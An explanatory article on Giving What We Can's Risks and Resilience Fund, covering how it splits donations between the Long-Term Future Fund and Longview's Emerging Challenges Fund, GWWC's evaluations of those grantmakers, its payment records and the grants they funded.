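# The Giving What We Can Risks and Resilience Fund

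## How the fund began and how it works

The Risks and Resilience Fund collects donations for work on global catastrophic risks, including work on AI safety. Giving What We Can (GWWC), a nonprofit that asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, created the fund in November 2023 and still runs it. GWWC generally passes the money to grantmakers whose work its researchers have assessed, and they choose the projects. Every recorded grant through July 2026 went to either the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), run by the grantmaking organisation EA Funds, or the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. In 2026 both organisations announced that they were closing those funds.

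The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can (GWWC) in Oxford in 2009. People who take its best-known pledge commit to giving at least 10% of their income. GWWC's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports about 20,000 pledgers and donors, who had given more than $500 million in total and were recording about $80 million in donations a year. The donations go to causes from global health to AI safety, and GWWC runs a donation platform for these causes. It does not evaluate individual charities, and the strategy rules out starting in 2026.

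"Global catastrophic risk" is a loose term for anything that could do severe harm worldwide. Existential risks are a narrower group of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Giving What We Can's appeal to donors, *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, gives the examples of unsafe AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and "stable totalitarianism". Nobody can run a trial to see whether a grant prevented a nuclear war, so results are much harder to measure than in, say, malaria prevention. Giving What We Can's page for the fund, *Risks and Resilience Fund*, calls the approach "hits-based", which means accepting that many grants will achieve little in the hope that a few achieve a great deal.

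### Charities, funds and funds of funds

A donor worried about these risks can give directly to a charity, such as a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but must then find the group, judge its work and learn whether it needs the money. A grantmaking fund such as the LTFF or the ECF does this work for donors. Many people pay in, and the fund's managers decide who receives the grants. The Risks and Resilience Fund mostly gives to other funds, which investors would call a fund of funds. GWWC judges the grantmakers, which it calls "evaluators". Its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* uses that word for both organisations that recommend charities and organisations that make grants.

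Giving What We Can's *Why we recommend using expert-led charitable funds* (2022) compares charitable funds to actively managed investment funds and argues that the case for charitable funds is stronger. Share prices already reflect most of what experts know, so stock pickers have little room to beat the market. Charities have no such price, and the best in a field may do at least ten times as much good as a typical one. Fund managers can also ask an organisation how much it needs, pay when it needs the money and check how it is spent. GWWC allows for exceptions, such as donors who have their own expertise or who think the best use of their money is a political campaign, which none of its recommended funds can support.

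This is a good argument for giving to a fund instead of picking a charity. It is a weaker argument for a fund of funds, where the extra benefit depends on whether GWWC can tell better grantmakers from worse ones and on how much trouble it saves the donor.

### The Longtermism Fund

GWWC had already started one fund in this field, fifteen months earlier. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Dhaliwal and Harris, 2022) introduced it on 11 August 2022. Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the lives of future generations is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill's book about longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, was about to come out, and the fund's founders expected the idea to reach a much wider public. They wanted donating to be an easy way for newly persuaded readers to act on it. Their model of success was the charity evaluator GiveWell, with its hundred thousand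 donors and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in donations.

GWWC started the fund, asked Longview to choose the grants, and wrote the launch announcement and the grant reports. Longview picked opportunities that suited the fund from those its staff were already investigating for their other grantmaking. It did not take applications.

The LTFF was already the most popular longtermist option among GWWC's members. The new fund was meant to differ from it in legibility, meaning how easily an ordinary donor can understand the case for a grant. The LTFF mostly made small and medium grants to very young organisations and to individuals, often early-career researchers, and it deliberately did not limit itself to grants that the public would readily understand. Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can said the Longtermism Fund was meant to support larger organisations with a case that most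 interested donors could follow, or organisations that would benefit from having many small backers instead of one big one.

A commenter on the announcement suspected that the best opportunities would not be legible enough for the fund. A GWWC researcher partly agreed, saying that some of the LTFF's smaller grants might well be more cost-effective than a typical grant from the new fund. But the researcher added that Longview could refer promising obscure projects to other funders, and that there was plenty of legible work to support. EA Funds had considered running a "Legible Longtermism Fund" itself but lacked the staff. On this view, the fund was valuable mainly because it would draw new money into the field, and less because it would find better grants than the LTFF could.

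The founders also considered fungibility, the extent to which a donation merely replaces money that another funder would have given. They expected the early grants to be fungible. If the fund gave to an organisation, a large foundation such as Open Philanthropy might give it less and spend the difference elsewhere. The founders did not think this was bad for donors who shared the large funders' values, but they warned that other donors might prefer to give to something else. They also argued that some grantees would rather have many donors than one foundation, and that good work was going unfunded. As evidence of unfunded work, they noted that the Future Fund, a large grantmaker at the time, had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round. This is weak evidence on its own, because a low acceptance rate does not show how good the rejected applications were.

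The fund made two rounds of grants while GWWC was writing its reports.

| Round | Recipient | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence | $70,000 | Graduate students, affiliated researchers and infrastructure for AI alignment research |
| December 2022 | SecureBio | $60,000 | Scientists, an air sanitisation trial and a policy unit |
| December 2022 | Rethink Priorities, General Longtermism Team | $30,000 | Research on existential risks |
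| December 2022 | Council on Strategic Risks | $15,000 | Nuclear weapons policy work and fellowships |
| August 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) | $220,000 | Mainly staff, for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities |
| August 2023 | Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard University | $110,000 | Computing and researchers for work on how AI models function internally |
| August 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative, biosecurity programme | $100,000 | A project on discouraging state biological weapons programmes |
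| August 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | Part of the salary of a director of research and administration |
| August 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $52,000 | A project on how conflicts could escalate to nuclear war |

The first round of grants totaled $175,000, which 295 donors had given in the fund's first few months. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) explains that the money was spread across AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk because even expert grantmakers did not know which of these would make the best use of the next dollar. The second round totaled $562,000, of which $330,000 went to AI work. By then, 598 donors had contributed more than $750,000 in total, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023).

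ARC Evals, the largest recipient, fitted the fund's brief well because its work was easy to understand without much background and it needed millions of dollars over the next 18 months. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test GPT-4 and Claude for certain dangerous abilities before their release. Two of the other grants are relevant to the worry about fungibility. Longview chose the Nuclear Threat Initiative's project because it thought this was probably the most promising work there that would otherwise lack funding. The disease centre reported that its usual funders mostly restricted their money to direct research and would not readily pay for an administrator.

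In the fund's first report, Giving What We Can promised payment in January 2023. It later admitted in a footnote that it should not have given that date, because the checks on recipients and the grant agreements were still unfinished. The second report came out two months late, with an apology.

### Separation and a new name

In November 2023 GWWC gave up its role in the Longtermism Fund. It wanted to decide more impartially whether to recommend the fund to donors, which was awkward because it had started the fund and wrote its publicity. Longview took full responsibility for the fund and renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend (2023) writes in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that GWWC notified previous donors on 28 November, and that the change did not materially affect grantmaking and mainly meant Longview would now publish its own grant reports.

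GWWC launched the Risks and Resilience Fund in the same week, as a separate fund rather than a successor to the Longtermism Fund. The Longtermism Fund continued as the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), with the same grantmakers. From the start, half of the Risks and Resilience Fund's budget went to the ECF and half to the LTFF. When Longview was closing the ECF in 2026, it suggested the Risks and Resilience Fund to donors as another way to support work on the same risks. In the same notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview mentioned that the ECF had received money from the Risks and Resilience Fund.

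### The launch of the cause area funds

Giving What We Can's *Announcing GWWC's new giving recommendations* offered donors 12 top-rated funds and 14 top-rated charities, taken from five "trusted evaluators". Donors often did not know how to choose between several top-rated funds in the same field. In November 2023, after its first round of evaluations, GWWC shortened that list and added a default option for each field.

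Giving What We Can (GWWC) announced three cause area funds on 27 November 2023 in *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds* (2023): the Global Health and Wellbeing Fund, the Effective Animal Advocacy Fund and the Risks and Resilience Fund. GWWC paid the Risks and Resilience Fund's first grants in the first quarter of 2024, using donations from the last quarter of 2023, which is why some accounts date the fund to 2024.

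GWWC did not try to rank the three fields. In GWWC's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session with its research team, Michael Townsend explained that the team looks for the most cost-effective options within each of several plausible worldviews. Someone who puts people before animals and wants strong evidence will give to global health, while someone more willing to bet on uncertain work may prefer catastrophic risks. If Townsend had donated that day, he would probably have given everything to the Risks and Resilience Fund. But only two people were deciding the recommendations, and they were reluctant to impose their personal views on contested questions. For donors with no preference, the team suggested splitting the money equally between the three funds as a "set-and-forget" option.

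### What happens to a donation

Donors give to the fund through GWWC's platform, either once or on a recurring basis. GWWC pools the donations, and each quarter its research team decides where to send the balance. The fund's second round, in June and July 2024, paid out donations from January through March, so a January gift took about five months or more to reach the LTFF or the ECF. The ECF in turn usually made grants only twice a year.

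GWWC can change how the fund's money is split between recipients whenever its research changes, and donors don't need to do anything. For example, in 2023 GWWC decided not to give money from a sister fund, the Effective Animal Advocacy Fund, to Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants programme because it judged another fund slightly better. GWWC's researchers looked again a year later, and Whitfield (2024), in *Evaluating Evaluators 2024*, announced a plan to give the programme half of the Effective Animal Advocacy Fund's budget.

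The Risks and Resilience Fund's rules allow GWWC to spend the money in three ways:

- It can give to a fund whose managers it has evaluated. The payments to the LTFF and the ECF are of this kind, which is the most common across the cause area funds.
- It can give to a particular charity or project that an evaluated grantmaker recommends. Giving What We Can offers the example of a grant to METR on Longview's advice.
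- It can give to a charity or project that its own team has reason to think highly effective, without relying on an evaluated grantmaker. GWWC expects to do this rarely, since its researchers specialise in judging evaluators.

The rules therefore allow considerably more than the fund has done so far. GWWC also acknowledges that the fund draws only on evaluators its team has had time to examine, and that a donor may know of another evaluator whose values and judgement suit them better.

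### Did donors need another fund?

Within a day of the launch, a commenter with the username MHR asked under Giving What We Can's (GWWC's) announcement why anyone needed the new funds when EA Funds already served donors who wanted a good default in each field. GWWC and EA Funds were then both projects of one charity, Effective Ventures. MHR argued that two competing sets of funds within one charity would add overhead and confusion, and that EA Funds could simply correct any faults GWWC's researchers found in its grantmaking.

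Sjir Hoeijmakers, of GWWC's research team, answered that EA Funds and GWWC's funds did different things. With one exception, EA Funds gave only to organisations that applied to it, and a limited group of expert managers chose the grants. GWWC's funds took no applications and aimed eventually to draw on nearly all impact-focused evaluators and grantmakers, including EA Funds. EA Funds did not use research by Longview or by Founders Pledge, another organisation that recommends charities and makes grants, whereas GWWC's funds already used Longview's research and would use Founders Pledge's.

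MHR accepted that the new funds might be useful as things stood, but would have preferred to reform EA Funds, for example by letting the LTFF make grants to groups that had not applied. A second critic said that in global health, both organisations' funds amounted to following GiveWell "with extra steps". Hoeijmakers had already conceded that the difference between them was smaller in that area.

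The reply was only partly convincing for the Risks and Resilience Fund. Half of the money was going to EA Funds anyway, so at launch a donor gained Longview's half and GWWC's promise to keep the choice up to date. The broad coverage that Hoeijmakers described has been slow to arrive. In November 2023 GWWC hoped to evaluate Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in 2024, but in 2026 Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* still lists it as unevaluated. The promise has been more useful. When the ECF closed, people with recurring donations to it had to decide where to give next, while donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund could leave that decision to GWWC.

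## How GWWC assessed the two recipient funds

GWWC divided the Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the LTFF and the ECF because of two evaluations that its research team published in November 2023. The team began six evaluations that year, two in each of its three cause areas, and finished five. Before then, nobody independent was checking the evaluators' work, and GWWC says it chose which evaluators to trust by their reputation and by whether their stated approach seemed to suit its donors.

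### Choosing the funds and setting the standard

The LTFF was an obvious candidate because GWWC's donors had been giving more to it than to other funds in the field, so the stakes were higher. GWWC gave this reason when a reader asked why it had not started with Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. It chose to assess Longview partly because of a survey, which asked 16 effective giving organisations, mostly national fundraising groups, which evaluator they did not yet rely on but would consider relying on after a positive review. Townsend reports that six named Longview, second to the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator that focuses on wellbeing. The survey measured interest in Longview and is weak evidence of how good its grants were.

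The researchers based their assessment on questions rather than a scoring model. They started with a long list, including whether the evaluator has a clear bar for funding, how often it drops an option after seriously investigating it, whether it checks what its past grants achieved, and whether it stands to lose anything by changing a recommendation. They then asked for documents, picked out the questions that would determine their decision, and showed these to the evaluator for comment. They stopped once they thought they could justify a decision. This took about 10 researcher-days per organisation on average, much of it spent on planning, internal discussion and correspondence.

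GWWC first described its standard as whether an evaluator "reliably" funded the most cost-effective opportunities under some plausible worldview. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could meet it. Townsend explained that the team had meant only that, among the options it had examined, no other clearly looked better in advance. A fund can pass this weaker test just because it has few competitors. GWWC acknowledged in its question-and-answer session that where a field has only one evaluator, that evaluator's recommendations might be the best available even if the team was not particularly impressed by its work.

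### The Long-Term Future Fund

Giving What We Can found that the LTFF attracted strong applicants and had a good basic process for choosing among them. It also thought the fund could use much more money, which matters for marginal cost-effectiveness, or how much good the next dollar would do. Even if a fund's earlier grants were good, another donation would achieve little unless the fund still had worthwhile projects it couldn't afford to support.

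GWWC's two main criticisms of the LTFF were that its managers recorded too little of their reasoning about grants and that applicants waited too long for answers. GWWC blamed both problems mainly on a rise in applications that the fund did not have the staff to handle.

The LTFF's departing chair described the strain on the fund in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. In 2020 the fund made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million, from 211 applications. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million, from 878 applications. The share of applications it funded rose from 16% to 30%. These figures do not show whether the applicants had improved or the managers had become less selective, though the chair saw no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had fallen.

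Most of the managers worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. The chair had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, which brought in projects that other funders never saw but created many more separate deadlines. After FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the Future Fund, collapsed in November 2022, more people applied to the LTFF, and each decision became harder because there was less money in the field. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days because a few applicants had waited a very long time.

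The fund's public explanations had also become less detailed, partly by choice. The chair had stopped requiring detailed grant reports because managers were overwhelmed, and thought making more good grants was more valuable than explaining them. A former manager, commenting on the chair's account, worried that the money moved mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision, and thought full-time staff and more structure could help.

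### The Emerging Challenges Fund

For the ECF, Townsend examined Longview's grantmaking as a whole, because he expected that some donations to the fund would free up money for Longview's other grants. Longview gave GWWC its internal process document, its questionnaires for grantees and an annotated list of its advisers. GWWC saw nearly the full case for several of the ECF's grants. For the rest, it saw only what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some of Longview's internal considerations. It also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations.

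The size of Longview's network and how actively Longview used it surprised the researchers. Longview had helped shape several projects it funded and had been closely involved in funding the creation of a new organisation. Advisers from the network joined discussions about particular grants, which made GWWC more comfortable with grants in technical areas where Longview lacked its own experts.

In almost every case where GWWC could read the internal reasoning, Longview had written down possible downsides or a case against the grant. When it went ahead, its process called for explaining why the case in favour was stronger. Longview then roughly ranked the available grants and funded those at the top, while also considering whether to save the money or pass an opportunity to another funder.

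Unlike the LTFF and several other evaluators, Longview had no fixed bar that a grant must clear and no single measure of how much good each grant would do. When GWWC raised this, Longview replied that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and that keeping a bar up to date would take time away from finding and checking grants. It said it would reconsider if it began making many more. GWWC came to think this might be the right choice. But an informal ranking only shows which of the available grants looks best, and GWWC had little evidence of how good a grant had to be for Longview to fund it. GWWC saw only one case in which Longview had investigated a grant thoroughly and then not funded it.

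Townsend described two grants without naming the recipients. The first was an ECF grant in a technical field, which another funder had referred to Longview. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered among the best-qualified people for the task, and talked to the previous funder. It considered what would happen without the grant, planned a follow-up and made part of the money conditional on the first year's results. GWWC looked for gaps or bad inferences and found nothing significant. But its researchers had no direct experience in the field, so they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

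The second grant was several years old and came from outside the ECF. GWWC knew the recipient and could judge the reasoning better. Several funders wanted to support the same organisation, and Longview had calculated its contribution to avoid a standoff in which each funder waited for another to pay. Longview had also written down the case against the grant and made forecasts, but its notes on the people involved contained nothing negative, which Townsend took as a sign of some bias. Longview's follow-up documents did not fully check the forecasts. GWWC checked them against public information and found that the recipient had done as well as Longview expected or better.

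That was encouraging, but it was one old grant from outside the fund GWWC was recommending. Other investigations were less thorough. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when renewing a grant. In at least one case there was very little discussion of how large the grant should be. Longview generally wrote more about larger grants, which is sensible. GWWC could not tell how much of the remaining variation arose because Longview had shared more documents for some grants than for others.

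### When another funder would have paid anyway

Fungibility affects the two funds differently. Suppose an AI safety group needs $100,000 and a foundation intends to pay all of it. If the ECF gives the group $40,000, the foundation pays $60,000 and spends the other $40,000 on the next project on its list. The group still has $100,000, so the ECF's donors have in effect paid for the foundation's next project. If the LTFF gives $40,000 to a researcher whom nobody else would have funded, the researcher can do work that would not otherwise have happened.

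This does not make the LTFF's grant better, because the comparison depends on the foundation's next project. If the researcher's project does 6 units of good per $1,000, the LTFF's grant adds 240 units. The ECF's grant adds 320 units if the foundation's next project does 8 units per $1,000, but only 160 if it does 4.

Townsend therefore asked whether Longview coordinated well with other funders, rather than treating fungibility as a fault in itself. He had seen documents that referred to Longview and another funder agreeing how much each would give and sharing their reasoning, but he had not checked any detailed examples. Because of fungibility, the case for the ECF depended partly on how well funders such as Open Philanthropy would use the money it freed, and GWWC had not evaluated Open Philanthropy.

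### Why GWWC split the money equally

Townsend's comparison of the two funds, together with the grant figures given above and in the ECF's first two rounds, comes out as follows.

| | LTFF | ECF |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipients | Individuals and new or small projects | Larger organisations |
| Average grant | About $35,000 in the year to March 2023 | About $82,000 across the first nine grants |
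| AI work | A larger share of grants | A smaller share of grants, though about 54% of the money in the first two rounds |
| Legibility | Many grants are hard to follow without background knowledge | Most donors should be able to follow the case for a grant |
| Time spent on each grant | Less | More |
| Chance that another funder would have paid | Lower | Higher |

Townsend also thought Longview's processes had less room for improvement than the LTFF's, but he did not conclude that Longview's grants did more good. A fund with a rough process can still do well if it finds projects others have missed. After studying both funds, Townsend no longer held his 2022 view that some of the LTFF's small grants might be the better ones.

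GWWC found "no clear, justifiable reasons" for a donor to prefer either fund for the next dollar, but it did not find that the funds were equally good. Townsend wrote that the team could not make a useful comparison, partly because judging marginal cost-effectiveness is harder in this field than in global health or animal welfare. One fund could have been twice as good as the other without the researchers being able to tell. In that case, an equal split would do 75% as much good as giving everything to the better fund, and 50% more than giving everything to the worse one.

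Splitting the money limits how badly GWWC can go wrong in choosing between the funds. The evaluations don't favor 50/50 in particular, since someone with no idea which fund is better should expect a 70/30 split to do as much good. GWWC had reason to think both funds could use the money, because each could make millions of dollars of grants a year and GWWC did not expect its payments to use up either fund's good opportunities in the short term. It said it might change the split if the Risks and Resilience Fund came to supply a large part of either fund's budget.

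### Conflicts of interest and missing comparisons

GWWC had started the ECF and decided to give up its role in the fund only partway through the evaluation. Townsend admitted that the team was then slow to tell Longview exactly what it was evaluating. The report also criticises GWWC for leaving the downsides of grants out of the public reports it wrote for the fund, although Longview's internal documents usually discussed them. Townsend thought the LTFF published less information overall but was more even-handed in what it did publish.

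Longview, like GWWC and EA Funds, was a project of the charity Effective Ventures. When a commenter asked what would happen if GWWC concluded that another of the charity's grantmakers was allocating money poorly, Hoeijmakers acknowledged the conflict of interest but said GWWC was under no pressure to recommend EA Funds. He hoped the evaluations showed that the team was not holding back its criticism. The remarks about slow replies and thin records partly support him, although GWWC still recommended the LTFF.

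Townsend and Hoeijmakers had some grantmaking experience in this field but not deep expertise. They asked for outside comments only at the review stage, and Townsend later wished they had done so earlier. Two of the three outside reviewers of the ECF report worked at Founders Pledge. More expertise might not have settled the matter, because specialists in global catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm.

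GWWC's choice of which funds to evaluate also limited its conclusions. It recommended both funds partly because it saw no "clearly better alternative", but it had not examined Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, the most important missing comparison. Several other large grantmakers worked in the field, but Townsend believed that ordinary donors could give through only one of them, Manifund, a platform for funding projects rather than an expert evaluator.

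### Are these recommendations comparable to GiveWell's?

In 2024 GWWC declined to recommend another Founders Pledge fund, which supports global health and development. Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* lists errors and poorly justified figures in that fund's cost-effectiveness estimates, along with doubts about its future after a senior researcher left. GWWC thought the fund might be as good as GiveWell's recommendations but could not justify saying so. Founders Pledge's research director, commenting on *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), doubted that anyone except GiveWell could meet that standard. The director thought GWWC was using GiveWell as the benchmark for methods and levels of certainty as well as for results.

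A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared this decision with the recommendations of the LTFF and the ECF. GWWC had turned down the health fund over specific faults in its calculations, but recommended the two catastrophic-risk funds in reports where it acknowledged limited information, limited expertise and conflicts of interest. GWWC usually presented its recommendations in all three fields together, and the commenter had thought that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell. The commenter suggested that GWWC put a small label next to riskier options on its website.

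Townsend, who had left GWWC by then, replied that GWWC aimed to help donors do the most good they could expect to, given their worldview, and that this might not mean choosing the best-vetted option. For example, someone very worried about AI would probably still want to give to the LTFF or the ECF, even knowing that the evidence was weaker than GiveWell's. Townsend agreed that readers might misunderstand how GWWC presented its recommendations, but saw no easy fix and worried that warning labels could make the funds look worse than they were.

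This is a good defence of making the recommendations, but it does not address the complaint about how GWWC presented them. Donors can only decide to accept the risk of weaker evidence if they know that GWWC has not checked every fund to the same standard. GWWC does state that the quality of its recommendations varies between fields, although its example is animal welfare.

Another commenter feared that evaluation would become more rigorous in global health and animal welfare while catastrophic-risk work fell behind. GWWC replied that its evaluations push evaluators in every field to improve, because one that failed to improve while a rival did would be less likely to keep its recommendation. This incentive depends on GWWC repeating its evaluations.

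Donors could have done some checking themselves if the funds had published more. Under Giving What We Can's original announcement, a commenter asked whether the LTFF, the ECF and EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund should explain more of their grants. They noted that the LTFF published its reasoning for only a tiny minority of grants and almost never followed up on results. The ECF published a few paragraphs on each grant, but the commenter thought Longview could probably share more with little extra effort because it had already done the work internally.

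### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

GWWC did not re-evaluate either fund in its next two rounds. In 2024 it completed three evaluations, all in global health and animal welfare. The LTFF and the ECF kept their recommendations and their equal shares based on the 2023 reports. In the same round, GWWC withdrew its recommendation of an animal charity's campaigns, partly because the evidence was out of date. It explained that it expected a grantmaker's approach to change more slowly than a single charity's work. This assumption was riskier for the LTFF than for most grantmakers because its managers changed often.

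The 2025 round covered only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute. GWWC spent about 20 researcher-days on each, twice the earlier average, according to Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. One reader suggested evaluating every evaluator in a field in the same year, so that all of them would face the same method. GWWC agreed this would be ideal but said it lacked the capacity. In late 2025, two years after it last examined either fund, GWWC named new evaluations of the LTFF and the ECF "among our next priorities" (Giving What We Can, *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, 2025).

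## How much the fund has paid and what the money supported

By the end of July 2026, the Risks and Resilience Fund had paid out about $2.15 million, half to the LTFF and half to the ECF. The table covers every payment Giving What We Can had listed by November 2026, with amounts rounded to the nearest dollar, pound or euro.

| Period | LTFF, $ | LTFF, £ | LTFF, € | ECF, $ | ECF, £ | ECF, € |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
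| January–March 2024 | 55,624 | 7,904 | 0 | 55,624 | 7,904 | 0 |
| June–July 2024 | 50,394 | 33,441 | 0 | 50,394 | 33,441 | 0 |
| October–November 2024 | 42,589 | 0 | 0 | 42,589 | 1,566 | 0 |
| March–April 2025 | 71,797 | 48,624 | 13,990 | 71,797 | 47,058 | 13,990 |
| July 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 325,156 | 44,870 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24,983 | 13,508 | 18,505 |
| December 2025 | 376,775 | 71,936 | 24,816 | 26,637 | 13,558 | 0 |
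| March 2026 | 59,623 | 16,501 | 13,801 | 59,623 | 16,501 | 20,111 |
| June–July 2026 | 68,672 | 37,835 | 8,481 | 68,672 | 37,835 | 8,481 |
| Total | 725,474 | 216,240 | 61,088 | 725,474 | 216,240 | 61,088 |

For the first two rounds, GWWC published only the balance it was dividing. This was £15,807.14 and $111,248.24 in the first round, and £66,881.91 and $100,788.62 in the second, so the table shows half of each amount. From October 2024, GWWC listed every transfer. Each recipient's transfers add up to exactly $619,455.74, £174,895.16 and €61,088.03, although many individual payments were unequal.

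The dollar total uses exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro, round figures close to the rates of the period. A pound worth five cents more would add about $22,000 to the total. At these rates, the fund paid out about $407,000 in 2024, $1.29 million in 2025 and $456,000 in the first seven months of 2026.

Much of the 2025 figure comes from a single balance, of which the ECF received $325,156 in July 2025 and the LTFF later received the same amount. These two payments make up 30% of all the money the fund has ever paid. One very large donation would be the simplest explanation, but GWWC has not said why the balance was so large.

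Giving What We Can had listed no payments after July 2026. At least one more payment to each of the two recipient funds should follow, because Giving What We Can has said it will still send them the donations it received before October 2026.

### The late payment to the LTFF

The LTFF received nothing from the fund between May and November 2025. During those months EA Funds was rejoining the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences, courses and an online forum for the effective altruism movement. The director of EA Funds dates the merger to mid-2025 in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*.

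In December 2025 GWWC sent the LTFF $376,775.23 and noted that the sum included amounts from previous months because of the merger. The sum equals what the ECF had received in dollars in July, October and December combined. The payment in pounds that month follows the same pattern, although GWWC's note covers only the dollar payment.

In all, about $447,000 reached the LTFF two to five months after the ECF had received its matching share. The ECF sometimes had to wait too, but for much less money. For example, about €6,300 of its March 2026 payment matched euros that the LTFF had received in December.

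### Grants by the ECF

The fund's money first reached the ECF in early 2024, so it could only have helped pay for grants from that year onward. Longview Philanthropy reported five ECF grants for 2024.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six European civil society organisations | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU AI Act | AI |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence | Nuclear weapons |
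| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing people with technical expertise in government | Technology policy |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy | AI and biosecurity |
| Pacific Forum | $50,000 | Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts | International security |

The five grants total $1.293 million, although Longview's partners shared the cost of the Pacific Forum project. Of this money, 57% clearly went to AI work and 16% to nuclear weapons work. The remaining 27% went to three organisations whose work covers several fields or does not fit into one. No grant was for biosecurity alone.

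The six European organisations had been invited to help draft the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act, a document on how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the law. Longview said the ECF suited them because ordinary donors could see why the work mattered, the organisations needed money quickly, and they would be more credible if no single interest group was paying for them. Longview called this a model for how it wanted the ECF to work. These are good reasons for the ECF to have paid instead of one large foundation, but they don't show how much the six organisations changed the Code.

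The ECF made six more grants in 2025. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) describes their purposes but gives no names or amounts. The policy grants funded work on the governance of advanced AI in the United States and Europe, including programmes that bring skilled people into government. They also funded discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. The research grants paid for tests of what AI systems can do, studies of whether AI could make biological weapons easier to develop, and work on how rapid AI progress might affect society.

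The ECF granted an estimated $1.3 million or so in 2025 and 2026. Longview Philanthropy reported in 2026 that the ECF had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022, and the grants announced through 2024 add up to about $2.2 million. The estimate is rough because Longview's partners also contributed to several of the announced grants.

Nearly everything in the 2025 summary involved AI, including the work on biological weapons. Donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund who were mainly concerned about nuclear war or natural pandemics were therefore mostly funding other work.

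Longview also runs private funds for people giving more than $100,000, and sends reports on them only to those donors. These funds support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. The ECF's legibility requirement ruled out much of that work, so money from the Risks and Resilience Fund could support it only indirectly, if an ECF grant allowed another Longview donor to fund it instead.

GWWC has never listed a payment from the Risks and Resilience Fund to METR, although it uses a grant to METR as an example of what the fund may do. The ECF made its grant to METR in August 2023, before the Risks and Resilience Fund existed.

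### Grants by the LTFF

Much less is known about what the LTFF did with its half. When it received its first payment in early 2024, it said it would spend the money on reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI, and gave three examples of recent grants:

- Yoav Tzfati received $62,150 for research on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge picks the winner. The project was to test, on simple maths problems, whether debate holds up against deliberate attempts to defeat it.
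- A former chief technology officer of a biosecurity startup received $27,450 for three months of research in new areas, such as whether digital minds could be sentient, with the aim of founding an organisation.
- Alfie Lamerton received $6,000 for a one-month review of the literature on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and its relevance to AI safety.

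The LTFF had made all three grants in the previous six months, so it had probably committed the money before GWWC's first payment arrived. The grants show the kind of work the LTFF supports, but the Risks and Resilience Fund probably didn't pay for them. For the second round, GWWC reported that the recipients had no updates and that the earlier statements still applied. GWWC's entries from October 2024 onward list only the date, amount and recipient.

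The LTFF's closing announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), confirms that it had become mostly focused on AI risk in its last few years. Some of its grants went to for-profit companies, and some paid for work close to policy and advocacy.

The fund manager who wrote the announcement was often most excited about the unusual grants, which also created the most legal work for CEA. Over time, CEA's operational limits affected which grants this manager was willing to consider. The LTFF may therefore have been somewhat more cautious than it seemed to donors who liked it for backing odd projects.

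### Following a $100 gift

If someone gave the Risks and Resilience Fund $100 in January 2024, the whole amount was available for grants because Giving What We Can (GWWC) takes no fee from donors or charities. GWWC pooled the donation with others from that quarter and sent $50 to each recipient in June or July.

The ECF pooled its $50 again, this time with money from its own donors. If each donor is treated as having paid for an equal slice of the ECF's 2024 grants, the $50 divides up like this:

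| Recipient | Share of the $50 |
|---|---|
| Six European civil society organisations | $28.35 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $8.12 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $5.80 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $5.80 |
| Pacific Forum | $1.93 |

This is only a bookkeeping convention. The ECF would almost certainly have supported the European organisations even if this donor had given nothing. Without the $50, Longview would have cut $50 from something else, perhaps from the last grant it made that year, but outsiders cannot tell which grant that was. If another funder gave less in response to the donation, the effect could have fallen outside the ECF.

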